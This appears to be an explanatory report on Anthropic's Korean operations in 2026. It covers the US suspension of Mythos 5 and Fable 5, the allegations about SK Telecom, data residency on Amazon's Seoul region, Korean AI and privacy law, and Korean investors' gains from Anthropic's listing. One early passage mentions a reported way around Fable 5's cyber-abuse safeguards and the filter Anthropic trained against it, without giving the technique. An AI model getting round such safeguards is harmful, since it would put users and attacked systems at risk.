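Anthropic replied that the bypass was much more limited than that. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. It argued that a narrow weakness should not be enough to recall a commercial product, since the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI developers. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

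The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but about 100 outside security professionals supported it in an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. The signatories argued that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

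Anthropic does not go that far. It describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at this work, and it defends Fable 5 on the grounds that safeguards hold back those abilities. By Anthropic's own account, then, the government had a stronger reason to restrict Mythos 5 than Fable 5.

### The allegations about SK Telecom

SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile carrier and an investor in Anthropic, announced its Glasswing membership on 4 June and said it was testing Mythos under strict rules, DigitalToday reported.

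The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report of 15 June that cited unnamed US officials. According to the Post, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get early access, and the government had approved it. The company later told officials that it had admitted about 50 more, but took several days to name them. Among the additions, officials found a Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China.

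The Post did not name the company, and all three big Korean carriers denied that the story was about them. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos. KT said an internal review had found no such problem. SK Telecom said nobody had confirmed the anonymous claims and there was no basis for linking it with China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

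Wired then identified the company as SK Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relays Wired's findings, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off the carrier shortly after the programme expanded in early June, and Anthropic did so immediately.

SK Telecom itself does very little business in China, where it had seven employees and earned about $1.9 million in 2024. It used to have closer links, including a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom, in which it also held a stake of about 6.6% until 2009. In 2025 it still reported an investment of roughly $17 million in the joint venture. Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to the wider SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy.

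That explanation does not make clear why SK Telecom would be treated differently from SK hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same group. SK hynix reportedly received Mythos access in the same expansion, but Tom's Hardware mentions no request to cut it off before the general order. Officials may have had a more specific concern about SK Telecom, or may have worried more about a phone network than a chip maker. No named official explains the difference in these accounts, and the reported complaint was about SK Telecom's ties, not about anything it did with Mythos.

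### Whether the two concerns were connected

Tom's Hardware treats the Fable 5 weakness as a separate dispute. Citing Wired's reporting, it says nobody was threatening export controls when Anthropic cut off SK Telecom. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, also based on Wired, says the two incidents together destroyed the White House's confidence in Anthropic.

Both versions can be largely right. The Amazon report seems to have triggered the order, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners may have been less willing to wait for an explanation. But the evidence for SK Telecom's part comes from anonymous sources and isn't entirely consistent. The officials who spoke to the Post said the administration had been considering controls for several weeks before 12 June. If so, it may have started considering them before Anthropic announced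 the Korean members on 2 June.

According to The Korea Times, the American news site Semafor gave another account, reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to the model. This could be a separate incident or a less precise version of the SK Telecom allegation.

If the order was only about Fable 5's safeguards, Korean organisations were affected by a dispute between Anthropic and Washington that they could not have influenced. But if SK Telecom contributed to the order, closer vetting of Korean members might help prevent another.

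### The effect on Korea

On Sunday 14 June, the science ministry was still trying to establish what the order covered. DigitalToday reported that officials were in contact with Anthropic and confirming the facts. This suggests that neither Anthropic nor Washington had given the ministry useful warning. Anthropic had little time to do so, since it received the order only hours before announcing the suspension.

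The Korean members of Project Glasswing (the internet security agency KISA, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom) reportedly lost access to Mythos before they could use it in earnest, according to 이. Wired reported that SK Telecom lost access several days before the others.

It is less clear what KISA lost. In early June, The Korea Times reported that the agency expected to receive Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic revealed in April, along with related security tools. The US order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so KISA might have been able to keep the older version. However, Korean reports generally described the members' Mythos access as blocked.

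The suspension also overshadowed the opening of Anthropic's Seoul office on 17 June. Co-founder Tom Brown was in Washington instead of Seoul, and reporters spent much of the press conference asking about the suspended models. Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's international head, would not say whether the Korean members had lost access or what restoring it would require. He also declined to discuss the reports about a Korean carrier or whether Amazon's interests had played a part.

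Ciauri said Anthropic was continuing its security work with partners through the models it still offered. He said many organisations other than large banks and operators of critical infrastructure were using Opus 4.8 to find and fix flaws. That was useful for an ordinary company to know, but less so for the Korean members, because SK Telecom runs a national phone network and KISA responds to attacks across the country.

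### "Within a few days"

Ciauri told the reporters he was confident access would return within a few days, according to Shin. Access to Fable 5 returned after two weeks, and Mythos 5 took longer in Korea.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 in the United States | Mythos 5 in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off | Off |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for a group of organisations | Still off |
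| 30 June | Controls lifted | Available to the approved group | Controls lifted, but no access |
| 1 July | Returning worldwide | Available to the approved group | No return date |

The first relief came nine days after the press conference and applied only to Americans. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, allowing the company to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. The approval covered around 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

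Ciauri correctly predicted that the controls would be temporary, but a Korean customer who had planned for an interruption of a few days would have needed another model for most of two weeks. His forecast was least accurate for the Korean members of Project Glasswing, whose questions he would not answer.

He also said that the same thing could happen to any AI company. He had a point, because the US government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026). But a review before release is much less disruptive than a recall, because customers have not started using the model. The article also reports that in February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The June suspension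 was therefore Anthropic's second serious clash with the US government in five months. Korean buyers had some reason to see Anthropic as a riskier supplier than OpenAI, at least for its newest models.

### What Anthropic promised Washington

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It said the filter stopped the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

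Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A Korean programmer who returned to Fable 5 in July might therefore get answers from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, to some questions that Fable 5 had handled in June. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer for access because Anthropic restored its own services first.

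Anthropic made four broader commitments to the US government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test both the models and the safeguards before general release.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
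- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic did not promise to maintain foreign customers' access, and nothing in its published commitments requires Washington to warn them. Earlier testing should still help Koreans indirectly, because if officials find a problem before a model is released, they can ask Anthropic to fix it without interrupting anyone's work. But it may also delay new models.

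The commitments also show how much stronger Washington's position is than Seoul's. US officials will see Anthropic's threat reports before publication, whereas the Korean memorandum, as far as the public summaries show, provides only for quick sharing.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). "Approve" is an unusual word for a product already on sale. Tristan Bove called the outcome a "fragile truce" in Fortune's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

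### Who in Korea can use Mythos now

The end of the controls did not automatically restore Mythos 5 in Korea. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the US government to extend access to more American and international members of Project Glasswing. A day later it added a notice saying access to both models "is now restored", which readers could easily take to include Korea. But *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that only vetted US organisations were getting Mythos 5 back.

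*美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제* (안, 2026) reports that, when asked on 1 July, neither the science ministry nor SK Telecom could add anything to Anthropic's announcement. It was still unclear when Korean members KISA, Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom would regain access.

Korean access to Mythos depended on more than the export order. The US government had lifted the legal restriction, but Anthropic was still consulting officials about foreign partners, so a Korean organisation could remain shut out without a formal ban that it could read or challenge.

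It is unclear whether any of the four has since regained access to Mythos. KISA's head discussed the model at a parliamentary audit in October, but he did not make clear whether his agency was using it. SK Telecom may find it hardest to regain access, since the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to cut it off specifically, days before the general order. Anthropic still named SK Telecom among its Korean partners at the Seoul opening, so the two companies had not broken off relations.

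Anthropic has since replaced the models at the centre of the dispute. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] IPO 앞둔 앤트로픽, '페이블·미토스 5.2' 공개…에이전트 협업 강화*, described them as faster and cheaper. Fable 5.2 is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

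Korean hospitals and security companies may be able to get access to the model through an application process, even if they never belonged to Project Glasswing, but access is not guaranteed. It is not clear whether foreign applicants face additional checks, or whether Anthropic has accepted any applicants from Korea.

### What would make access more secure

A contract can reduce a customer's losses from an interruption, but it can't require Anthropic to disobey a US order. A promise of a month's notice wouldn't have helped in June, because Anthropic itself had none. A customer could more usefully ask for a named replacement model, a refund for lost service and help with moving its systems. Large buyers such as LG CNS can probably negotiate such terms. A small company that pays by card will usually have to accept Anthropic's standard terms, so it may do better to buy through an integrator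 that takes responsibility for keeping the service running.

Customers can also prepare without Anthropic's help. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that could call a restricted model and check which model it would use instead. A Korean bank that did this could discover that its fraud-checking tool always used the newest Claude model, and set the tool to use an older one. It would also need to test the replacement, because a model that keeps the service running may still break the bank's rules or its promises to customers.

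Only an agreement with Washington would deal with the order itself. The approval of 26 June is a possible precedent, since the Commerce Department restored access for a selected group without opening it to everyone. Korea could propose its own list, starting with KISA, and agree with the US government on how to check members' foreign ties before they receive access. Such a process might have settled the questions about SK Telecom privately. The United States would be unlikely to give up its power to suspend a model in an emergency, so Korea could more realistically seek advance notice where possible and a quick review for approved Korean users.

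For now, a second supplier is easier to get. In May, before the suspension, OpenAI agreed to give Korea access to its cybersecurity programme for governments. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea*, reported that Korea and Japan would join the United States and Canada as the only countries using it. The Japanese government responded to the June order by stepping up its contacts with OpenAI and Google.

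A working arrangement with OpenAI would have protected KISA well in June, because the order applied only to Anthropic. But KISA would have needed to train its staff on OpenAI's model and finish its security checks beforehand. A contract with a second American company also would not help against an order that covered both companies.

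## Can data stay in Korea, and does Korean law reach Anthropic?

By early November 2026, Amazon's Seoul data centres could run two recent Claude models without sending requests abroad, but not Anthropic's newest ones. Korean privacy and AI laws apply to Anthropic wherever its computers are. However, fines under the AI law are tiny for a company of its size, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has named the local representative the law appears to require.

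### One letter to a bank

Suppose a customer writes to a Korean bank to complain about a refused loan, and an employee asks Claude to summarise the letter and draft a reply. The bank's software adds the customer's income and repayment record and sends everything as one request. A computer running Claude processes the request and produces an answer, a step called inference. The supplier may then keep a copy, for example to investigate misuse, and the bank will usually keep its own for auditors.

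Storage and processing can happen in different countries. A bank could keep every copy of a letter in Seoul even if Claude processed it in Virginia. Storage and processing could also both happen in Seoul on computers owned by an American company.

Anthropic has not announced data processing in Korea for customers who buy from it directly. At the office opening in June, KiYoung Choi, its head in Korea, said the company was still reviewing data residency and local infrastructure. A bank with a direct contract should assume that the letter may leave the country unless the contract rules this out.

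Amazon's Bedrock service gives the bank more control over where its requests are processed. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three ways to route a request. In-Region processing keeps it in one group of data centres, such as Seoul. Geographic routing can move it within a wider area, such as Japan or the European Union, and global routing can send it to any commercial Amazon region that supports the model.

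| Arrangement | Where Claude reads the letter | Who runs the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Possibly abroad | Anthropic or its cloud partners |
| Bedrock, global routing | Any supported Amazon region | Amazon |
| Bedrock, in-Region in Seoul | Seoul | Amazon |
| Claude in the bank's own data centre | The bank's building | Amazon |

With global routing, the letter may be processed abroad without being stored there. AWS (2026) offers Claude Opus 5 through Bedrock with "zero data retention" by default, which means the service does not keep requests and answers after processing them. But the letter would still have crossed the border, which may be enough to break a bank's rules.

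The bank still needs records for audits. Noh Kyung-hoon, of Amazon's Korean cloud business, said banks could keep them in a private section of Amazon's Seoul cloud. He also said Anthropic does not train its models on customers' data, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] 앤트로픽 "AWS 서울 리전에 최신 모델 투입…韓 금융 서비스 개발*.

A bank that buys Claude through Amazon should also check which product it has bought. AWS (2026) says in its Claude Sonnet 5 announcement that Bedrock keeps data within Amazon's infrastructure. That statement does not automatically cover Claude Platform on AWS, which Amazon sells as a separate route to Anthropic's own platform.

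### What runs in Seoul

On 27 August, Choi promised to bring Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to Amazon's Seoul region but did not say when. ZDNet Korea reported that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was available there.

Amazon's list does not quite match that report. It gives 30 July, four weeks before Choi spoke, as the end date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Seoul, and shows an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, running there until 13 November. Amazon may have let existing customers use 3.5 Sonnet past its end date. Either way, a Korean bank that could not send data abroad was limited to a model about two years old.

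In August, Korean customers could already use Opus 5 through Seoul if they accepted global routing, the only kind AWS's *Claude Opus 5* then listed for the city. By early November, an updated version also listed in-Region processing in Seoul. *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur en* (Blanco, 2026), a web-hosting company's blog post that cites an Amazon announcement, dates the change to 29 September. If that date is right, Choi's promise took about a month to fulfil.

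| Model, early November 2026 | Can Amazon process requests entirely in Seoul? |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No, global routing only |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No, global routing only |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No, global routing only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No, global routing only |

Korean banks can therefore use good models that run in Korea, but not the latest ones. Opus 5 will remain on Bedrock until at least 24 July 2027, so a bank has time to build something with it. Amazon has not said whether a successor will run in Seoul by then.

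Keeping data in the country is harder in Korea than in Japan, Australia or India, which each have two Amazon regions. Amazon can move a request between a country's two regions without sending it abroad, and in November it offered this kind of routing for Opus 5.5 in Japan. Korea has only one region, so a model must either run in Seoul or process the data in another country. In-Region requests cannot move elsewhere when Seoul is busy, and Amazon limits how much each customer can use there.

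A bank can also send data abroad by mistake. Opus 5 offers both global routing and in-Region routing from Seoul, and only the in-Region option guarantees that data stays there. The programmer chooses between them by setting the model name and region in the bank's software. Amazon's sample code for Opus 5 uses the global version and connects to Virginia, so a programmer who copied it unchanged would send the customer's letter out of Korea.

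### Hanwha Solutions and "in-region"

When it opened the Seoul office, Anthropic wrote that Hanwha Solutions' use of Claude through Bedrock met "strict in-region data-residency and security requirements". It did not say which region. In June, Amazon's Seoul region could not process requests to Anthropic's current models locally, so Hanwha might have used an older model there or chosen regions in other countries where its employees work. "In-region" might also have meant a wider area, since Amazon could then route Claude Sonnet 4 requests from Seoul across Asia-Pacific. Hanwha's case is good evidence that a large Korean company can limit where its data goes when it uses Claude, but it does not show that the data stayed in Korea.

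### Claude in the bank's own building

On 2 December 2026, Amazon announced a way for customers to run Claude in their own data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) presents it as a service for regulated industries. 한 (2026) writes in *'클로드' 쓰려 클라우드 갈 필요 없다…AWS, 기업 내부로 AI 영토 확장* that it could attract companies that had struggled to use AI in the public cloud because of security rules and limits on sending data out.

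The service uses AWS AI Factories, where the customer supplies the building and electricity, and Amazon installs and manages the equipment. The complaint letter would never have to leave the bank's premises. But the bank would not own Claude and could not treat it like a downloaded open-weight model. The bank would also need enough work to justify dedicated equipment, so the option will probably suit a large banking group better than a small savings bank.

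Amazon's control also affects confidentiality. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. If Bedrock keeps no copy of the letter, they could get little from Bedrock, but they could still demand the bank's audit records in Amazon's Seoul cloud. Encrypting those records with keys that only the bank holds would protect them better than just storing them in Seoul.

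Local processing would not have prevented the June suspension either. Amazon's customers also lost Fable 5 and got it back on 1 July, as Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed.

### What Korean data rules require

Korea does not generally ban companies from sending personal data abroad. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, a company can do so with the person's separate consent or on one of several other grounds. For example, a company that needs a foreign contractor to process or store data to provide a service can send the data without that consent if it discloses the transfer in its privacy policy. A Korean online shop could therefore use Claude abroad to answer customers, provided it met the law's conditions.

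In-Region processing in Seoul matters for banks because they face tighter rules. Since 2019, financial regulations have let them put customers' identification numbers and personal credit information on cloud services, but the computers must normally be in Korea. The complaint letter includes a repayment record, so this rule probably applies to it. Noh put the principle more simply in August, saying that personal data in finance must stay in the country.

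It does not remove the second obstacle, network separation. After hackers attacked banks and broadcasters in 2013, Korean regulators made financial firms cut their internal systems off from the internet. This makes the systems harder to hack, but it also stops employees from connecting an internal loan system to an outside AI service.

In August 2024, the Financial Services Commission began to relax the rule by letting firms apply for temporary exemptions to use generative AI through a regulatory sandbox, where they can try a service under extra security conditions. The exemptions can cover pseudonymised data, in which the bank replaces names and other identifying details with codes. In January 2026, financial regulators proposed letting firms use internet-based software on internal networks without applying case by case, but excluded software that handles identification numbers or personal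 credit information.

A bank that wants Claude to read the original letter may therefore need both processing in Seoul and an exemption. In August, Choi said Anthropic was developing a version of Claude for Financial Services and ready-made AI agents to suit Korean financial rules and working practices.

To sell cloud services to government bodies, a company normally needs a separate certification under the Cloud Security Assurance Program, run by the internet security agency KISA. The lowest of the program's three levels is for systems that handle public information and no personal data, and the higher levels require stricter separation from private customers. Amazon obtained the lowest level in 2025. A ministry could use a service certified at that level to answer general questions about passport fees, but would need a higher level for one that reads passport applications. It would also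 have to check that the certificate covered Claude on Bedrock as well as Amazon's basic cloud services.

This limits Anthropic's public-sector ambitions more than its friendly relations with the science ministry would suggest. The June memorandum on AI safety does not certify Claude for use on government systems.

### What the AI Basic Act asks of a foreign company

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so Anthropic would have come under it without a Seoul office. Three sets of duties matter most:

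- A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and must label what the system produces.
- The developer of a very powerful model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and report the results to the science ministry.
- A company that provides "high-impact" AI, meaning AI for sensitive purposes such as medical care or loan decisions, must manage risks, provide for human supervision and be able to explain results as far as technically possible.

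The first duty clearly applies to Anthropic's own Claude app. But if the bank builds a chatbot on Claude, the bank provides the service and has to inform its customers.

It is harder to tell whether the second applies. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations during training and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the model is. Officials said in January that no existing model met all of them. Anthropic has released much more capable models since then, but does not publish how much computation it used to train them.

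The third duty depends on what the bank does with Claude. Summarising a complaint about a refused loan is probably not high-impact, but deciding whether to grant the loan could be. Minbyun, an association of Korean human rights lawyers, has criticised the Act for protecting hospitals, financial companies and public bodies as "users" of AI, instead of the people their decisions affect. On that reading, the Act protects the bank more than the customer who was refused a loan.

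### The domestic representative

Foreign AI companies above a certain size must also name a domestic representative with an address in Korea. The representative, which can be a person or a company, submits safety reports to the ministry, asks it to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures required for such systems. If the representative breaks the rules while doing this work, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them.

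A company has to meet only one of the main thresholds, which are based on the previous year:

| Threshold | Does Anthropic meet it? |
|---|---|
| Total revenue of at least 1 trillion won | Almost certainly |
| Korean revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won | Probably; card payments in October 2026 alone were about 109 billion won |
| At least 1 million daily Korean users on average over the last three months of the year | Probably not; about 480,000 people opened the app on an average weekday in October 2026 |

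Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $5 billion in August 2025. At that pace, the company would have taken in about $1.7 billion, or more than 2 trillion won, in the last four months of 2025, enough to meet the first threshold for 2026.

However, the duty to appoint a representative applies only to companies with no address or place of business in Korea. Anthropic could argue that it does not need one because its new subsidiary, Anthropic Korea, is its place of business. But the subsidiary is a separate legal person, and if the American parent provides Claude, the parent may still have no Korean address of its own.

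The second reading is more convincing because it matches Korean privacy law, which has a similar duty to appoint a representative. Since October 2025, that law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint the subsidiary. Lawmakers would not have needed this rule if having a subsidiary removed the duty. The AI Basic Act, as originally passed, did not say who must be appointed, so Anthropic could choose its subsidiary or an outside firm.

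It is unclear whether Anthropic has named a "domestic representative" to act for the foreign parent. Choi's title of "representative director" does not settle the matter, because in that role he acts for Anthropic Korea. Anthropic's announcements of his appointment and of the office opening mention only that role.

The fine for failing to name a domestic representative is at most 30 million won. Anthropic's Korean card customers paid the company about that much every twelve minutes in October. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so Anthropic faces little financial pressure to comply before late January 2027.

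### How much responsibility a local office carries

Korean lawmakers have long complained that when foreign technology companies send the heads of their Korean units to parliamentary hearings, those executives say headquarters makes the decisions. This criticism partly applies to Anthropic Korea. Its registered purposes are mostly selling and supporting Claude, and Anthropic develops its models elsewhere. A customer harmed by a faulty model might win a case against the Korean company and still find that the company has little money and no control over the model.

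Supporters of local offices can answer that an office makes a foreign company easier to reach, because officials can deliver documents to it, inspect its premises and question its staff. That is useful, but it doesn't make the office responsible for the model. To enforce that responsibility, Korean authorities have to act against the parent company.

Korean privacy law can reach foreign companies, even those without a Korean company. In 2023, the Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI for reporting a data leak late, although OpenAI didn't set up a Korean company until almost two years later. The leak affected 687 Korean users, and the fine was only 3.6 million won. In 2022, the commission had fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won for using people's online activity for advertising without proper consent. In 2025, it got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend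 downloads of its chatbot in Korea, and later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent.

The commission does not appear to have published a finding on Claude. In 2024 it examined AI services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and WRTN and recommended better protection of personal data, but it did not name Anthropic. The lack of a finding does not show that Claude complies with Korean law, especially since far fewer Koreans used it in 2024.

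The critics are therefore right about the AI Basic Act for now, because Anthropic could ignore the duty to appoint a representative at almost no cost. Their argument is weaker for privacy law. Since September 2026, a company can be fined up to 10% of its total revenue for the most serious violations, such as repeated or very large-scale ones, and up to 3% for others. At Anthropic's July 2026 revenue run-rate of more than $65 billion, the maximum fines would be roughly $6.5 billion and $2 billion.

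If the complaint letter leaked, the customer would probably turn to the bank first, because the bank chose to give the letter to Claude. The bank would then have to recover its losses from Amazon, Anthropic or an integrator, depending on who made the mistake and which of them had signed the contract. Before it sends the first letter, the bank should settle who would be liable to it and whether a Korean court would hear the dispute.

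## Who gains financially from Anthropic's Korean ties

Some Korean companies have already profited from Anthropic's success. SK Telecom, which invested almost three years before the Seoul office opened, has made the largest known gain. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix also own shares in Anthropic, and they sell memory chips that its computing depends on. Anthropic, in turn, earns money from Koreans who pay for Claude.

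### SK Telecom's 38.6 million shares

SK Telecom first invested in Anthropic through its venture capital arm in Silicon Valley. It added $100 million in August 2023, according to SK Telecom's *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic*. It also became a commercial partner. Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) describes a joint plan to adapt a language model for phone companies, for tasks such as customer service.

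Digital Today reported that the $100 million bought about 2% of Anthropic, which implies that the company was then worth about $5 billion. SK Telecom now owns only about 0.3%, because Anthropic has since issued many new shares to other investors. The holding still became far more valuable, because Anthropic's value grew much faster than SK Telecom's percentage shrank.

SK Telecom bought another 157,189 Anthropic shares for about 134 billion won in the first half of 2026, according to *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'* (성, 2026). Its chief executive, Jung Jae-heon, said the company got the chance because it had invested early, according to *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것* (안, 2026). The purchase brought SK Telecom's total spending to about $200 million and its holding to 3.86 million shares.

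Anthropic split each share into ten in September, which turned SK Telecom's holding into 38.6 million shares. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, and its shares closed that day at $97.17. At that price, SK Telecom's holding was worth about $3.75 billion, nearly 19 times what it had paid.

Almost all of that gain comes from the early shares, which cost little more than $100 million and were worth about $3.6 billion at the first day's close. The shares bought in 2026 had risen only about 50% in won.

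Other published values for the stake mostly reflect different share prices. 성 (2026), in *[특징주] SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*, values it at $3.2 billion, which matches Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share. Some reports also put the holding at about 40 million shares, assuming that SK Telecom's early investment was protected against dilution. SK Telecom has not confirmed this.

### Why the gain is not yet cash

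SK Telecom can spend the $3.75 billion only if it sells its stake, and the share price can change before then. On 20 November, the second day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell to $87.28 at one point, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and to as low as $83.05, according to Park's *After SpaceX's volatile debut, ETF managers take more cautious approach toward Anthropic* (2026). At $83.05, SK Telecom's stake was worth about $545 million less than at the previous close. That loss was more than two and a half times the company's total investment.

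SK Telecom probably could not have sold its Anthropic shares that week anyway. Early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell. Lee Seung-woong, an analyst at Yuanta Securities, expects SK Telecom's to end in mid-May 2027. The actual terms are confidential, according to *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법* (전, 2026), so outsiders don't know how many shares SK Telecom can sell or when.

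The Miami Herald reported that SK Telecom would probably record the gain as "other comprehensive income", which raises a company's net assets but not its annual profit. SK Telecom gained almost 2 trillion won on paper from Anthropic in the first half of 2026. That was more than five times its net profit for all of 2025, when a large data leak hurt its results and led it to cancel the year-end dividend.

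No sale of SK Telecom's stake has come to light, before or after the listing. In February, the company refused to discuss selling the stake or using it to pay dividends, according to Asia Business Daily's *Operating Profit Plunges 41% Last Year Due to Hacking Fallout*. In October, it said it would not sell and that cooperation was the main purpose, according to the headline of 정 (2026), *[앤스로픽, 상장] SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조..."지분 매도 없다. 협력 목적 커*.

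On 4 November, finance chief Park Jong-seok left the possibility of a sale more open, saying that SK Telecom would decide based on its business ties with Anthropic, market conditions and how much money it needed for growth. The Korea Times described this as weighing a sale, while 전 reported that SK Telecom was not currently considering one. Both reports can be true, since Park explained how the company would decide but did not say that it had started deciding. SK Telecom's last published share count dates from the end of June, so its next annual report will be a better check on whether it has sold any shares.

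SK Telecom's shareholders could profit sooner, by selling their shares. The share price nearly doubled between the start of January and late August, to about 104,000 won, partly because investors expected Anthropic to list. By the morning after the listing, it had fallen almost 30%, to 73,200 won, which still left anyone who had bought in January well ahead.

### How Anthropic's spending reaches Korean chip makers

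Samsung Electronics and SK hynix joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026. Anthropic named both as strategic infrastructure partners, along with the American memory maker Micron. The amount each Korean company invested is not public, though Lee reported that each stake was said to be worth billions of dollars. If they paid the same price per share as SK Telecom did that half-year, their Anthropic shares had also risen by about half in won by the close of the first day of trading.

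Their larger gain probably comes from selling chips. To produce each piece of an answer, an AI processor must read a lot of data from memory, and sits idle if the data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips next to the processor, with many connections between them. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most of that money goes to other companies before any reaches Korea. Anthropic mainly rents computers from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Those companies buy processors from designers such as Nvidia or have their own designs made. The memory is one component of the finished processor.

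If half of what Anthropic pays a cloud company went to processors, and memory made up a fifth of a processor's price, only $10 of every $100 would reach memory makers, and the Korean companies would share it with Micron. The real proportions vary and are mostly secret. But even a small fraction of $900 billion is a lot of money. Anthropic's prospectus listed computing among the uses for the money it raised in November.

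The Korean companies could deal directly with Anthropic. In its May announcement, Anthropic mentioned the Korean companies' role in supplying "memory, storage and logic chips". Logic chips do the calculating, and Samsung makes them to other companies' designs, so the wording may hint at a processor of Anthropic's own. But published accounts of the announcement mention no order, price or delivery date. Micron also joined the $26 billion private share sale that accompanied the November listing, but Reuters' list of investors includes neither Korean company.

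Samsung and SK hynix take on extra risk by owning shares in a customer. If Anthropic grows more slowly than expected, they could lose chip orders while their stakes fall in value. But their chip sales do not depend on Anthropic in particular, because OpenAI and Google would also need memory chips if Anthropic's customers moved to them.

### Smaller stakes and cautious investors

LG CNS has held a stake in Anthropic since 2023 through LG Technology Ventures, the group's venture capital arm. In the second half of 2025, Naver's American investment arm put reportedly about 10 billion won into an outside fund that holds Anthropic shares. SK Telecom's holding was worth hundreds of times more than Naver's investment, according to 유 (2026) in *SKT는 '투자 잭팟', 네이버는?*. 김 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 나스닥 상장 초읽기···SKT·한투파트너스 '투자 잭팟' 기대* that Korea Investment Partners, a venture capital firm, also invested before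 the listing.

Ordinary Koreans had to wait until trading began to buy Anthropic shares. On the first day, they bought $163.8 million worth through 11 large brokerages, about a fifth of what they had spent on the rocket company SpaceX on its first day in June (*Korean Retail Investors Bought $163.8 Million of Anthropic on Debut Day*, International Business Times, 2026). Anthropic received none of this money, which went to whoever sold the shares. Those who bought at the closing price were down about 10% within a day.

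The weak demand had more to do with SpaceX and the stock market than with Anthropic's prospects in Korea. Mirae Asset Securities had tried to get SpaceX shares for its Korean clients at the offer price, received none, and promised to compensate them. Some space-themed funds later fell by more than half. Lee (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic's blockbuster IPO is getting a muted reception in Korea* that no Korean brokerage was among Anthropic's 22 underwriters, the banks that sell new shares to investors, and that the financial regulator had asked firms to show restraint in their marketing. Share prices were also falling in both countries.

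### Jobs in Seoul and a possible data centre

The office brings salaries, rent and some work for local lawyers and event organisers. Anthropic has not published its Seoul headcount or the size of its Korean investment. If one in fifty of its employees worked in Seoul, that would be about 100 people. These jobs are probably well paid, but they would have little effect on the national economy. More jobs could come from the integrators, which need engineers to install Claude for customers.

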